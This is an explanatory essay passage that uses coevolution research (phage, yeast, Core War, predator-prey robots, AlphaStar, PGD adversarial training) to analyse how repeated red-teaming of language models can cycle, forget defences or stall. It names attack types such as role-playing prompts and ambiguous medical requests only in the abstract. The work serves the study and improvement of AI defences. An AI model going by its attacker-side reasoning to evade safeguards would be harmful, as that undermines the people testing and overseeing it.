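Bacteria and the viruses that infect them allow a direct test, because researchers can freeze samples of both and later pit any generation of one against any generation of the other. According to *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*, the early experiments mostly used the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* and lasted only half a cycle to one and a half cycles, where a full cycle means that the bacteria evolve resistance and the virus then overcomes it. The bacteria usually won by changing the surface molecule that the virus attached to, and the virus did not evolve a way to infect them again. This is one of the endings Dawkins and Krebs described, in which one side gains an advantage that the other cannot counter.

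In 2002 Buckling and Rainey reported a much longer coevolution experiment with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a virus called Φ2. They started several populations from identical bacteria and identical viruses and let the two evolve together in each. The bacteria came to resist a wider range of viruses, and the viruses came to infect a wider range of bacteria, as the gene-for-gene model predicts. But the populations also diverged. Bacteria resisted the viruses from their own population better than those from others, so part of the resistance they had gained was specific to the viruses they had met.

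*Antagonistic coevolution accelerates molecular evolution*, a later study of the same two species, compared viruses that evolved alongside evolving bacteria with viruses that faced bacteria the researchers held constant. The viruses' genes changed far faster when the bacteria evolved too. Viral populations also diverged much more from one another, and this divergence was associated with the range of hosts they could infect.

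Hall and colleagues (2011), in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, combined infection tests on *P. fluorescens* and Φ2 with sequences of the viral gene for the tail fibre, which affects which bacteria the virus can infect. The escalation typical of short experiments slowed over time, while the rotation of individual types continued and accounted for a growing share of the change in both populations. Hall and colleagues attributed the slowdown to the disadvantages of being a generalist: viruses lost more fitness as they infected more hosts, and bacteria as they resisted more viruses. Poullain, Gandon and colleagues (2008), in *The Evolution of Specificity in Evolving and Coevolving Antagonistic Interactions*, had already measured such a loss in individual viruses. The first rounds of a contest may therefore be a poor guide to later ones, so a developer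 who sees breadth grow over four rounds cannot assume that it will keep growing over forty.

Testing each side against its past opponents distinguishes arms races from fluctuating selection. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* explains that resistance and infectivity rise steadily over time in an arms race. Under fluctuating selection, each side does best against opponents from the recent past and worse against older ones. Viruses on horse chestnut leaves showed the pattern of fluctuating selection. They infected bacteria from the recent past most easily and were less likely to infect bacteria from four months earlier in the season. Arms races are more common in laboratory flasks.

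Experimental conditions may explain part of that difference. In *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution*, Gómez, Ashby and Buckling (2015) let bacteria and viruses evolve together in small containers of soil. Mixing the soil turned fluctuating selection into an arms race, as they had predicted, because mixing exposes bacteria to more viruses. More food had a similar effect in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, by Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014). So the same two species can escalate or cycle, depending on how often they meet and how much food is available. If this carries over to language models, a defender that faces many kinds of attack in every round is under more pressure to become broadly resistant than one that faces them one at a time.

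### A yeast lineage that lost to its ancestor

In fluctuating selection, types come and go within a population. More surprisingly, a single line of descent can improve at every step and end up worse than where it started. Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, found such a case in an experiment that evolved about 600 yeast populations for 1,000 generations. In one population, a late descendant unexpectedly lost to the ancestor when the two grew together.

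Buskirk and colleagues competed clones from generations 0, 335 and 1,000 in pairs. The middle clone was 3.8 percent fitter than the early one, and the late clone was 1.2 percent fitter than the middle one. But the late clone often lost to the early one, even though adding the two gains would give it an advantage of about 5 percent. It could win only if it made up a large enough share of the mixture at the start.

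The explanation was a virus that lives inside yeast cells. The ancestral virus made its host produce a toxin that kills other yeast and made the host immune to that toxin. By generation 335, the virus in this lineage had stopped producing the toxin but still gave immunity. By generation 1,000 it did neither, so the ancestor could poison the late clone even though the late clone had better genes for growth.

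To check this, Buskirk and colleagues removed the virus from the early clone. The late clone then had a 4.3 percent fitness advantage over it, whatever the late clone's starting share. They also put the middle clone's virus into early yeast that had no virus, and found no significant difference in fitness from early yeast with the original virus. The yeast's own mutations therefore accounted for the first gain, while the damaged virus spread because it outcompeted intact copies inside the cells.

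Of 142 populations with the same ancestor, about half had lost some or all of their killing ability by generation 1,000, and about 10 percent had lost both killing and immunity. The researchers traced the full sequence from such losses to defeat by an ancestor in only one lineage, so they do not know how common it is. Something similar could plausibly happen in red teaming. If an attack falls out of use, the model could lose a defence that training no longer rewards while its other abilities improve. The latest version would then beat the previous one on every current test but be vulnerable again to an attack from the first round.

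### The mathematics of going in circles

A relation is intransitive when A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that trains only to beat its latest version moves from rock to paper, from paper to scissors and from scissors back to rock. Each version beats the one before, but after 300 updates the learner is playing rock again. If it chose each move a third of the time, no opponent could beat it on average, but training for the best reply to the latest version always leads to a single move.

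Separate attackers and defenders can cycle with only two options each. The attacker uses method 1, and the defender learns to block it. The attacker then switches to method 2, the defender switches its protection to match, and method 1 works again. In this example, the defender cycles only because it can't maintain both protections at once or doesn't retain the first.

Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, devised games in which researchers can compare victories with an outside measure of quality. In their intransitive numbers game, each player is a pair of numbers, and higher is better for both. To decide a match, one looks for the number on which the two players differ less. The player that is higher on that number wins. Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, give three players that form a cycle:

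| Match | Difference in first number | Difference in second number | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) against (−1, 2) | 1 | 2 | (0, 0), on the first number |
| (−1, 2) against (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | (−1, 2), on the second number |
| (2, 1) against (0, 0) | 2 | 1 | (2, 1), on the second number |

A learner that moves from (2, 1) to (−1, 2) and then to (0, 0) beats its previous version both times, while the sum of its numbers falls from 3 to 1 to 0.

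Such cycles don't always prevent progress. Funes and Pujals analysed a learner that makes a small random change to itself and keeps the change if the new version beats the old one. In the numbers game, half of all small changes win. Half of these raise both numbers, and the other half raise one number slightly while lowering the other by more. The gains from the first kind outweigh the net losses from the second, so the learner improves at a steady average rate.

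Their general result is that the outcome depends on the average winning step. If winning steps cancel out exactly, the learner wanders at random, and neither a larger population nor a requirement to beat several recent predecessors helps. If the average step leads to positions that lose to the starting point, the learner moves steadily in the wrong direction and almost always loses to its distant ancestors. This assumes that the rule for winning is the same at every position and that the numbers have no upper limit. Real contests may satisfy neither condition, although Bucci and Pollack proved in *Geometrical Aspects of Co-evolution* that a large class of coevolution problems can be written as games that compare numbers.

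### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Most contests contain both a ranking and cycles. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) shows how to separate the two. Let φ(v, w) be the margin by which player v beats player w, so that φ(w, v) = −φ(v, w). In a purely transitive game, every player has a rating f, and the margin is the difference in ratings: φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w). In a purely cyclic game, each player's margins average zero, so a player that beats some opponents must lose to others. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. A player's rating is its average margin against the whole population, and the cyclic part is what remains of the margins after subtracting the differences in ratings.

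Suppose A beats B by 3, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 1. Each player ties with itself, so the ratings are:

- f(A) = (0 + 3 − 1)/3 = 2/3
- f(B) = (−3 + 0 + 3)/3 = 0
- f(C) = (1 − 3 + 0)/3 = −2/3

Subtracting the difference in ratings from each margin gives the cyclic part:

| Match | Actual margin | Difference in ratings | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 2/3 | 7/3 |
| B over C | 3 | 2/3 | 7/3 |
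| C over A | 1 | −4/3 | 7/3 |

A has the highest rating and C the lowest, but C beats A. The ratings predict that C will lose by 4/3, and the cycle adds 7/3 in C's favour, so C wins by 1. The remainder is the same in every row because differences in ratings always cancel around a loop. The actual margins around this loop add up to 7, all of which comes from the cyclic part.

The same calculation works for red teaming if each round's attacker and defender count as one player. A player's margin over another is its attacker's success rate against the other's defender minus the other attacker's success rate against its defender. Of the two invented runs with identical logs at the start of this subject, the second is purely cyclic. Each round's player beats the previous round's by 65 percentage points, the first round's player beats the third's by 65, and all three ratings are zero. In the first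 run, the ratings rise from −38.3 to 0 to 38.3, with a remainder of only 6.7 points.

A cyclic remainder does not prove that there is a loop. The first run has a remainder even though later pairs beat all earlier ones, because the third pair beats the first by 70 points, less than the 90 that the two single-round margins of 45 add up to. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) makes a similar point about a related way of splitting games, and gives rare examples in which players have a perfectly consistent order but the method finds only cyclic components. To find real loops, a developer has to check which pairs beat which.

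Ratings also depend on who is in the pool. If two exact copies of C join A, B and C, A's rating falls to 0 and B's rises to 6/5, so B becomes the leader although nobody has changed how they play. A red-teaming benchmark with hundreds of variations on one attack can shift a ranking of defenders in the same way. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) traces the wrong predictions of Elo ratings, used in chess, to the cyclic part, which a single number per player can't represent.

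According to *A-PSRO* (2023), real games typically have both a part where strategies can be ranked and a cyclic part, and learning methods that follow the slope of the reward often stall in the cyclic part. For red teaming, the useful questions are therefore how large each part is and whether training moves the model up the ranking as it cycles.

### Cycling and progress in the same run

Both happened at once in a recent experiment with Core War, a programming game from 1984. Small programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer, and each is written to make the others crash. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to propose changes to warriors, and evolved a new champion in each round to defeat earlier ones. In one version, the only opponent was the previous round's champion. The researchers ran 96 lineages, each starting from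 a different human-written warrior, and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors.

Champions trained against only the latest opponent formed many rock-paper-scissors loops, but they still defeated or tied a growing share of human-written warriors over the rounds, as did champions from versions with longer memories. Training against the full history reduced the number of loops by 77 percent. Beating a single changing opponent was thus enough for some global progress, even though champions often lost to earlier ones. This result is less clear because every round started its search from all previous champions, so the search could still build on old solutions that no longer served as opponents.

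An experiment with simulated animals gave a stronger hint that a chase can build general skill. In *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence*, Wagner, Zaman and colleagues (2013) evolved digital prey for about 19,500 generations, in 30 worlds where predators could evolve and 30 where they could not. Prey that lived with predators tried many more ways of moving. For long stretches their behaviour became no more complex, but they kept getting harder to catch, and the rate of attacks fell by about a third over the run. Predators brought back from the middle of a run attacked early prey more often than late prey, which shows that the prey had improved.

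The prey also gained a skill that was useful outside the contest. They had evolved to sense predators and flee, and they apparently reused parts of this behaviour to sense food and approach it. When the researchers blinded them to food, their fitness fell by almost 10 percent, compared with less than 1 percent for prey that had evolved without predators. In new worlds without predators, the typical population that had evolved with them won 23.5 of 30 competitions, compared with 7 for populations that had evolved without them. Fleeing and foraging both depend on using information from the senses, so these prey could turn a defence into a different skill, which Hillis's networks had no way to do. A language model's responses to attacks also draw on abilities that it uses for other tasks, so transfer is at least possible.

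### Forgetting

Intransitive contests are only one reason a learner may fail to make lasting progress. A learner can also forget a defence that its current opponents no longer test, just as the yeast lost its immunity. If an old opponent returns, forgetting produces a cycle even in a game where one broad strategy could beat every opponent.

Some researchers think that cycling itself protects against forgetting. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) argues that an attacker can exploit any skill the defenders abandon, which forces them to keep a broad range of skills. In its simulations, attackers and defenders learned against each other. The defenders' survival time rose and fell repeatedly, and when one side stopped adapting, the other soon stopped developing new strategies.

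This holds only if old attacks come back before the skill is gone. If a defence loses a fifth of its remaining strength in every round without practice, about half is left after three rounds, which might be how long an attacker rotating through a few methods takes to return to each one. After 30 rounds, almost none is left. Rises and falls in survival time also don't show that the defenders kept their old skills, since defenders who relearned each skill from scratch would produce the same curve.

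In red teaming, a developer can detect forgetting by rerunning saved attacks. For example, role-playing prompts might succeed 30 percent of the time in the first round, 5 percent in the third and 25 percent in the tenth, by which time the attacker has stopped using them.

### Disengagement

Learning can also stop because one side wins every contest, as happened with Miconi and Channon's simulated creatures. Cartlidge and Bullock call this disengagement in *Caring versus Sharing*. Scores no longer separate better players from worse ones, and both populations drift.

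Cartlidge and Bullock demonstrated this with two populations of 25 strings, each with 100 binary digits that all began as 0. In a contest, the string with more ones won, so both sides had the same goal and strategic cycles were impossible. Mutation favoured one population, the parasites. A mutated digit became a 1 with probability 0.75 in the parasites and 0.5 in the other population, the hosts. In a typical run, the parasites pulled so far ahead that every host lost to every parasite. Selection then had no differences in results to act on, and the hosts drifted back toward 50 ones and the parasites toward 75. One such spell lasted from about generation 250 to 500 and ended only when a lucky mutation closed the gap.

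The researchers then repeated the run with the same random numbers but changed the parasites' scoring at generation 250. Parasites now scored highest if they won three-quarters as often as the best parasite, so those that sometimes lost had more offspring. The long spell of disengagement disappeared. When the milder scoring applied from the start, both sides stayed at a high level throughout, including the parasites, which the scoring had held back.

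A learner can lose most of its training signal well before the contest becomes completely one-sided. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that if the chance of winning follows the Elo formula, training against a much weaker opponent teaches almost nothing. A small gain in skill changes the chance of winning, P, in proportion to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 in an even match and 0.0099 when P is 99 percent, about 25 times less.

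In red teaming, disengagement usually looks like a successful defence, because the attack success rate stays near zero round after round. If one attack in a thousand works, a batch of 100 has only about a 10 percent chance of containing a success, so the attacker gets almost no signal about which attempts were better. Meanwhile, other training may keep changing the defender, and no attack is good enough to reveal a weakened defence. The opposite case, in which the attacker nearly always succeeds, is easier to spot. The attacker is then under no pressure to improve, and the defender produces too few good answers to learn from.

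A truly resistant model would also produce a near-zero attack success rate. But if an attacker from outside the run soon finds attacks that work, the rate was low because the old attacker had fallen too far behind the model.

### Mediocre stable states

Sometimes both sides still win often enough to learn, but neither has a reason to leave a poor strategy. Cartlidge and Bullock call this a "mediocre stable state", in which the strategies settle. In *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015), Casas uses a similar phrase, "mediocre objective stasis", for populations that instead keep changing in cycles without real improvement.

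Their example is a matching game between hosts and parasites, each a string of 100 digits. A host wins by matching at least 30 of a parasite's digits, and otherwise the parasite wins. If a parasite has many 1s, the contest will probably involve only the places where it has a 1, and if it has many 0s, only the places where it has a 0. With ordinary scoring, the host population gained 1s, which beat parasites rich in 1s. The parasites then shifted toward 0s, and the hosts followed.

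A common way to stop such a chase is to reward a strategy for beating opponents that few others can beat, which keeps different specialists alive. But the population can then settle into a stable mix of specialists without any good generalist. Some hosts may do well against parasites rich in 1s, for example, and others against parasites rich in 0s. Cartlidge and Bullock found that this kind of reward was prone to such states, whereas milder scoring for parasites resisted them in the games they studied. Scoring that is too mild also causes stagnation. In the contest over 1s, when the parasites' target win rate was too low, both sides tended to stay closely matched below their best level.

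A red-teaming run could settle in a similar way. Suppose an attacker sends mostly ambiguous requests, such as questions about medicines that might come from a worried parent or from a poisoner, and the judge marks a fifth of the answers as failures. Refusing all these requests would lower the defender's helpfulness score more than it raised its safety score. The attacker also gets more reward from small variations on these requests than from its first attempts at something new. The attack success rate then stays near 20 percent, with similar prompts in every round. Old attacks work no better than before, so the developer sees no forgetting, and the attacker still succeeds often enough to learn. The developer finds the weakness only when someone tries a kind of attack that neither side had reason to explore.

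## How keeping old and varied opponents makes skill last

Training against old opponents rewards a learner for keeping defences that its latest opponent doesn't test. Researchers have developed several ways to do this, which differ in how they choose among past opponents and whether they also search for new ones.

### The hall of fame

Evolutionary algorithms often copy their best individuals into the next generation so that these can have more offspring. Rosin and Belew saw another use for such copies, as test opponents for later generations, and proposed keeping them permanently in a "hall of fame". Each generation then goes as follows:

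1. The program copies the best individual on each side into that side's archive.
2. It draws a random sample of opponents from the other side's archive.
3. It scores the current individuals against this sample and breeds from the best.

A trick that beats only the newest opponent earns little when training also includes older ones. In red teaming, the developer would save the attacker from every round and train the defender on attacks sampled from all of them. A defender that had lost its resistance to role-playing prompts would then lose points whenever the sample included those prompts.

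### Answering the average of the past

In fictitious play, a game theory idea that George Brown published in 1951, the learner chooses the best reply to the average of everything its opponents have played so far. Sampling evenly from a hall of fame does roughly the same, because the score against a random sample estimates the score against the average.

Rock-paper-scissors shows the effect of keeping old opponents. A learner that plays only to beat its own last move cycles forever. If it instead starts with rock, always chooses the move that does best against all its past moves, and switches only when another move does strictly better, it plays rock once, paper three times, scissors six times, rock nine times, paper 12 times, and so on. From the third streak on, each is three games longer than the one before.

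| Streaks completed | Games played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best reply's wins minus losses, per 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 10.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% | 30.0 |
| 6 | 46 | 21.7% | 32.6% | 45.7% | 13.0 |
| 12 | 199 | 27.6% | 33.2% | 39.2% | 6.0 |
| 30 | 1,306 | 31.1% | 33.3% | 35.6% | 2.3 |
| 300 | 134,551 | 33.1% | 33.3% | 33.6% | 0.2 |

The last column gives the advantage of an opponent who knows these percentages and plays the best single move against them. This advantage shrinks toward zero as the record approaches the balanced mixture of one third each. Every game of scissors makes rock a better reply to the record, so each streak eventually ends. Streaks get longer because changing the best reply to a longer record takes more games, but the total number of games grows much faster. The 300th streak lasts 897 games and makes up less than 1 percent of the record.

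The learner that answers only the last move also plays each move a third of the time, but this is the right mixture only because the three moves are symmetrical. If rock's win over scissors counted double, the mixture that no opponent could beat on average would be a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors. The cycling learner would still play each move a third of the time, and an opponent who always played rock would gain an average of a third of a point per game. Fictitious play would still approach the right mixture. Julia Robinson proved that it does so in every two-player game with a finite number of moves in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

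Only the record becomes balanced, though. Even after 134,551 games, the learner's next move is a single move that an opponent can beat. To benefit from the balance, a developer has to choose at random among all the saved versions or train one model to imitate their average behaviour. Random choice also protects a chatbot less than it protects a game player, because the attacker can try again. If an attack beats one version in three and the chatbot picks a version at random for each message, an attacker who tries ten times has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

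### Answering a computed mixture

Fictitious play gives every past game the same weight, so a long run of similar opponents dominates the average. Policy-space response oracles, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, compute the weights instead. A policy is a complete way of playing, and an oracle here is any training procedure that finds a good reply to a given mixture of policies. The method repeats three steps:

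1. Play all saved policies against each other and record the results in a table.
2. Compute a mixture of the saved policies that none of them can beat on average, called a Nash equilibrium of the table.
3. Train a new policy to beat that mixture, and save it.

In rock-paper-scissors, if the table starts with only rock, the oracle adds paper. Paper beats rock, so the computed mixture is all paper, and the oracle adds scissors. With all three moves in the table, the mixture is one third each. No reply beats it, so the process ends after two additions. A hundred extra copies of rock would not change rock's combined weight in the mixture, but they would fill most of a hall of fame.

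Every new policy has to play all the old ones, so the number of pairings grows with the square of the number of policies. The result also depends on the oracle's ability to find new strategies. If training had failed to discover scissors, the process would have stopped at paper, and the table would not have shown that a strategy was missing. Similarly, when a red-team attacker can't find a new method, the developer can't tell from that result whether one exists.

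### Leagues and exploiters

Leagues deal with that gap by assigning some learners to look for weaknesses. The best-known example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that in 2019 reached Grandmaster level, the top rank, in the strategy game StarCraft II. Its league had three kinds of player:

- Main agents were the players that DeepMind wanted to make strong. They played about a third of their games against their current selves and the rest against saved players, with extra games against those that still beat them.
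- Main exploiters trained only against the main agents, to find flaws in them.
- League exploiters trained against saved players from the whole league, to find flaws that many of them shared.

An exploiter only has to beat the main agents, so it can use a risky opening that would lose to most other opponents. The league saves a copy of the exploiter, and the main agents then have to learn to stop that opening. DeepMind also regularly reset exploiters to an early state so that they would look for new strategies instead of refining their last one. Unlike a hall of fame, which contains only the opponents that past training happened to produce, a league keeps adding opponents trained to beat the current main agents.

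### Specialists and generalists in Core War

The Digital Red Queen experiment shows how narrow a skill can be when the learner has only one opponent. In the experiment, a language model improved warriors, which are programs that compete in the game Core War. Before their multi-round runs, Kumar and colleagues ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written warriors, with 1,000 attempted improvements per search. Together, the resulting warriors beat 89.1 percent of the human-written ones and beat or tied 96.3 percent. Warriors that the language model wrote without evolution beat only 1.7 percent on average.

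But a single evolved program beat or tied only 27.9 percent of opponents on average. The combined figure is weak evidence of skill, because ten programs that each beat or tied a random 27.9 percent of opponents would together beat or tie about 96 percent. The 294 programs together did no better, which suggests that they mostly beat or tied the same opponents. Similarly, a red team that pools many narrow attackers can break nearly every model it has tested without having any single attacker that is likely to break the next one.

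In the main experiment, which ran 96 lineages, each new warrior fought all the champions in its training history at once. At each moment of a battle, the surviving warriors shared a fixed reward, so a warrior gained by staying alive and eliminating others. The search also sorted candidates by how many processes they started and how much memory they covered, and saved the best of each kind. When Kumar and colleagues saved only one warrior overall, the search produced worse warriors, especially in later rounds.

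Extending that history from one champion to ten produced the 77 percent drop in rock-paper-scissors loops, the clearest benefit of keeping old opponents. There is less evidence that broad skill requires a long history, since results against the 317 human test warriors improved even without a long history. One of the better warriors beat 80 percent of the human warriors and tied another 4 percent.

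Champions from different lineages also became more alike in how well they did against each human warrior, although their source code did not. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as a pull toward one general-purpose way of playing. The effect was weak, since it appeared only in statistics across all 96 lineages, some lineages showed no sign of it, and on the fitted curve full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Some slowing within each lineage was inevitable, because each new champion is a smaller fraction of a growing history and so changes the task less, but that doesn't explain why separate lineages became more alike.

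The test set may have included the warriors the lineages started from, but for any one lineage that would be a single opponent out of 317. A more important limit is that all 317 play the same game under the same rules. The champions became better at Core War against unfamiliar opponents, but nobody tested whether anything they learned would help with another task.

### Four methods on predator and prey robots

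Core War tested the length of memory. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* compares different ways of choosing opponents, using simulated predator and prey robots in a walled arena three metres across. A predator scores higher the sooner it touches the prey, and the prey's score is one minus the predator's. Each method had ten runs of 75 billion simulation steps:

- Archive is the hall of fame, with ten opponents drawn at random for each generation.
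- Maxsolve* limits the archive to 25,000 opponents and deletes one when another does at least as well against opponents from every period.
- Archive* evolves ten populations on each side, which all add their champions to a shared archive.
- Generalist has no archive. It keeps 80 predators and 80 prey, and regularly trains ten robots from one side against ten strong opponents from the other. It then tests the trained robots against all 80 opponents, and lets them replace the worst robots on their side only if they do better overall.

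To measure historical progress, the researchers tested robots from 11 points in each run against opponents from all 11 points. With every method, robots generally did better against older opponents than against later ones, but only Generalist robots improved in every phase. For global progress, the researchers took one champion predator and one champion prey from each run and matched all 40 predators against all 40 prey:

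| Method | Average predator score | Average prey score |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

Generalist beat each of the other methods in both roles, and Archive* beat Archive in both, all by statistically significant margins. Direct matches between Archive* and Maxsolve* showed no significant difference. The p-values were 0.112 for predators and 0.044 for prey, and the researchers' threshold was 0.0167. These matches therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that Archive* ranks above Maxsolve*.

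All four methods include some safeguard against cycling, so comparing them can't show how much a safeguard helps. In an earlier experiment, Simione and Nolfi ran an earlier form of Generalist and a plain version for 150,000 generations, five times each. The plain version scored every robot against all 80 current opponents and produced no sign of lasting progress against past or future ones. With Generalist's check on held-back opponents, prey kept getting better at escaping the final generation's predators until about generation 120,000, and predators kept improving against the final prey until about generation 80,000. Choosing training opponents with different weaknesses, and giving more credit for good results against strong ones, improved the robots further. Facing many opponents at once was not enough for lasting progress, probably because all 80 came from the same moment in the run and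 changed together.

A developer could use the same check in red teaming by keeping some attackers out of training and accepting an updated defender only if it does no worse against them. After many rounds, these attackers will have influenced which defenders were accepted, so the developer needs other attackers for the final test.

### When a hall of fame made robots worse

Miconi discusses an experiment in which robots evolved against a hall of fame of past opponents lost to robots evolved without one. If training against all past opponents can make a learner weaker, a good record against them is poor evidence of general skill.

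The experiment, from Nolfi and Floreano's *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, had two set-ups. In the original one, predators had a camera, while prey could move twice as fast but sensed only what was within a few centimetres. The standard version tested each robot against the champions of the previous ten generations. The populations cycled through the same strategies. When predators chased, prey did best by moving fast. Predators then did better by waiting for the prey to come close, so prey did better by staying still near a wall, and then chasing worked again.

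The hall-of-fame version drew ten opponents at random from all previous generations. This made strategies much more stable, which gave evolution time to refine them. When Nolfi and Floreano matched champions from the two versions against each other, the hall-of-fame champions tended to be more effective, though their advantage was smaller than their excellent record against their own ancestors suggested.

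Nolfi and Floreano then gave the prey a camera too. Prey could now counter better predators by improving their strategy instead of switching to another, and both sides made lasting progress in the standard version. The hall-of-fame robots again did better against ancestors, but this time they tended to lose to the standard ones. Three of the four comparisons between champions favoured the standard version, and the results varied a lot between runs. Simione and Nolfi later cited the experiment as evidence that a hall of fame produces less effective robots, but didn't mention the set-up in which it did better. The standard version also had a memory of ten generations, so the experiment compared a short memory with a long one.

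Nolfi and Floreano's explanation is that new challenges become rarer as the archive grows. If ten opponents are drawn from 100 generations, the newest champion has a 10 percent chance of being in the sample. After 1,000 generations, that chance falls to 1 percent. Evolution then works toward an almost fixed target, which coevolution was meant to avoid. Miconi calls this "ossification".

This suggests mixing old opponents with current ones, as AlphaStar's league did. Miconi tried this with simulated creatures that fought each other. Each creature faced the current opposing champion and three opponents drawn from the last 15 champions. After 200,000 contests, these creatures did significantly better than creatures that had faced only the three best current opponents, although they had done worse early on. Their lead over creatures that had faced the four best current opponents was too small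 to rule out chance. Adding more current opponents stopped helping after three or four.

Archive* keeps opponents from just as far back as the ordinary hall of fame does, but it draws them from ten populations that can develop different strategies, and its robots were better in both roles. The objection is therefore strong against a hall of fame that draws every opponent from a single line of descent, but much weaker against keeping old opponents in general.

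### What carries over to unseen opponents

Keeping an archive of old opponents protects the learner against their return, as long as it still meets each one often enough. If the archive holds 25,000 opponents and ten are drawn per generation, the learner meets each one about once every 2,500 generations. If an old attack is unlike everything else in the archive, the learner may lose its defence against that attack between meetings.

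Remembering every past opponent doesn't ensure progress against unseen ones. Miconi cites a proof by Ficici that a learner can keep improving its average score against all known opponents while getting worse against the full set of possible ones. For example, suppose there are 100 possible attackers and ten are saved in an archive. Defender D stops nine of the saved attackers and 20 of the other 90, while defender E stops seven of the saved ones and 60 of the others. Training against the archive favours D, even though D stops only 29 of the 100 attackers and E stops 67. The error becomes visible only when enough of the other attackers enter the archive. Ficici also proved that if the goal is a Nash equilibrium, a champion displaced by new opponents never needs to be brought back, but this requires keeping every opponent and testing against all of them.

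Variety makes a mistake like choosing D less likely, because a more varied archive represents the full set better. But the opponents also have to be good. Some researchers trained players of the board game Othello against randomly generated opponents, which are always new and as varied as the generator allows. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* notes that these players did considerably worse than players trained with a form of Maxsolve, because random opponents never get stronger.

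A high average against varied opponents also doesn't rule out a simple weakness. One of the Generalist champions was an effective predator against most prey, but it had never met a certain champion prey from another run in training. When that prey moved back and forth in front of it, the predator spun harmlessly on the spot.

Tests on unseen opponents allow a limited guarantee. If a developer draws 300 new attackers at random from some source and all of them fail, the developer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of attackers from that source would succeed. The calculation doesn't apply to someone who studies the defender and searches for a tactic that beats it, because that person is not a random draw from the source.

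## Adversarial training in image recognition and Go

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. Researchers have studied it longest in image recognition. The work closest to repeated red teaming is in Go, where researchers attacked and retrained a program over several rounds, then trained new attackers against the final version. In both fields the attacker searches for a weakness in one particular model.

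### The objective and the training loop

An image classifier may label a photograph correctly but get it wrong after someone changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence against such changes as a single optimisation problem:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

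Here θ is the network's weights, x an image, y its correct label and δ a change to the image. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and the loss L is higher when the network's answer is worse. The attacker looks for the δ that gives the maximum inside the brackets, and the defender looks for weights that keep the average of those maxima low.

Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change every pixel a little. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, each colour value could move by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Training repeats four steps:

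1. Take a batch of labelled photographs and move each one to a random point within the allowed set.
2. Calculate which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss, and move every pixel a small step that way. Pull back any pixel that has gone past the limit. Do this seven times.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss on the changed photographs.
4. Take the next batch and search again, now against the updated network.

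The search in the second step is called projected gradient descent, or PGD.

Adversarial training lowered this type of network's accuracy on unaltered test photographs from 95.2 to 87.3 percent. But the adversarially trained network still labelled 45.8 percent of photographs correctly when the attacker searched for 20 steps instead of seven. On handwritten digits, an easier task, the adversarially trained network labelled 89.3 percent correctly against the strongest attack the researchers tried.

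This resistance carried over to photographs absent from training and to other methods of searching the same set. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the searches ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that a network trained to resist PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients, the slopes that show how each pixel affects the loss. Later measurements fit this fairly well. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested classifiers on the larger ImageNet collection with 100 steps of PGD and with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attack methods. For 11 of the classifiers it lists, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by only 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points more than PGD did.

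But the set S is a person's choice, and the objective gives the network no reason to resist anything outside it.

### Two classifiers and two attacks

A small example shows why a classifier can resist one set but be weak against another. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of four numbers by a weight, adds the results, and answers "yes" if the sum is positive. The input is (1.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) and the correct answer is "yes". Classifier A has weights (1, 0, 0, 0), so only the first number affects its answer. Classifier B has weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Both get a sum of 1.2, which is their margin of safety.

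If the attacker may change every number by up to 1, the best attack lowers all four numbers by 1. A's margin falls by 1, while B's falls by 4 × 0.5 = 2. If instead the changes may total 1.5, the best attack applies the whole change to the number with the largest weight. A's margin then falls by 1.5, and B's falls by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

| | No attack | Each number may change by up to 1 | Changes may total 1.5 |
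|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Classifier B | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.45 |

Of these two, training against the attack on every number selects A, which fails against the concentrated attack. Longer training would not change that, because A does better on the training objective.

Training on both attacks doesn't always solve the problem either. Suppose the classifier must also answer "no" to the mirror-image input (−1.2, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4). An attacker who may change every number can turn the "yes" input into (0.3, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4). An attacker who may change the numbers by a total of 1.5 can turn the "no" input into the same four numbers by raising the first one. Any answer the classifier gives for those four numbers is wrong in one of the two cases.

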